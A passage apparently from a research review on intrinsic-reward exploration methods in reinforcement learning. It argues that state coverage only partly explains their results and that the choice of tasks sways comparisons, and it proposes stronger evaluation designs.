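Other results suggest that coverage is only part of the explanation. In Joseph and colleagues' grid worlds, visiting highly varied states gave a clear advantage on only one task. Proto-RL and Keller and colleagues' variant of APT both reward distance from stored states, yet their mean gains differ by more than 27 percentage points. The two methods measure distance in different learned representations, so what counts as coverage depends on which differences between states each representation preserves. Separating the explanations would require comparing data sets that cover the same states but differ in how much the ensemble disagreed when the agent collected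 them, which none of these studies did.

The choice of tasks can also affect which reward looks best. Disagreement did better than prediction error on Sekar and colleagues' eight main tasks but not on the other twelve, and adding a preference for order to CEE-US improved building but made throwing worse. A stronger test would fix a large and varied set of tasks before anyone designed the reward. It would include tasks that depend on rare events as well as tasks that almost any movement helps the agent learn.
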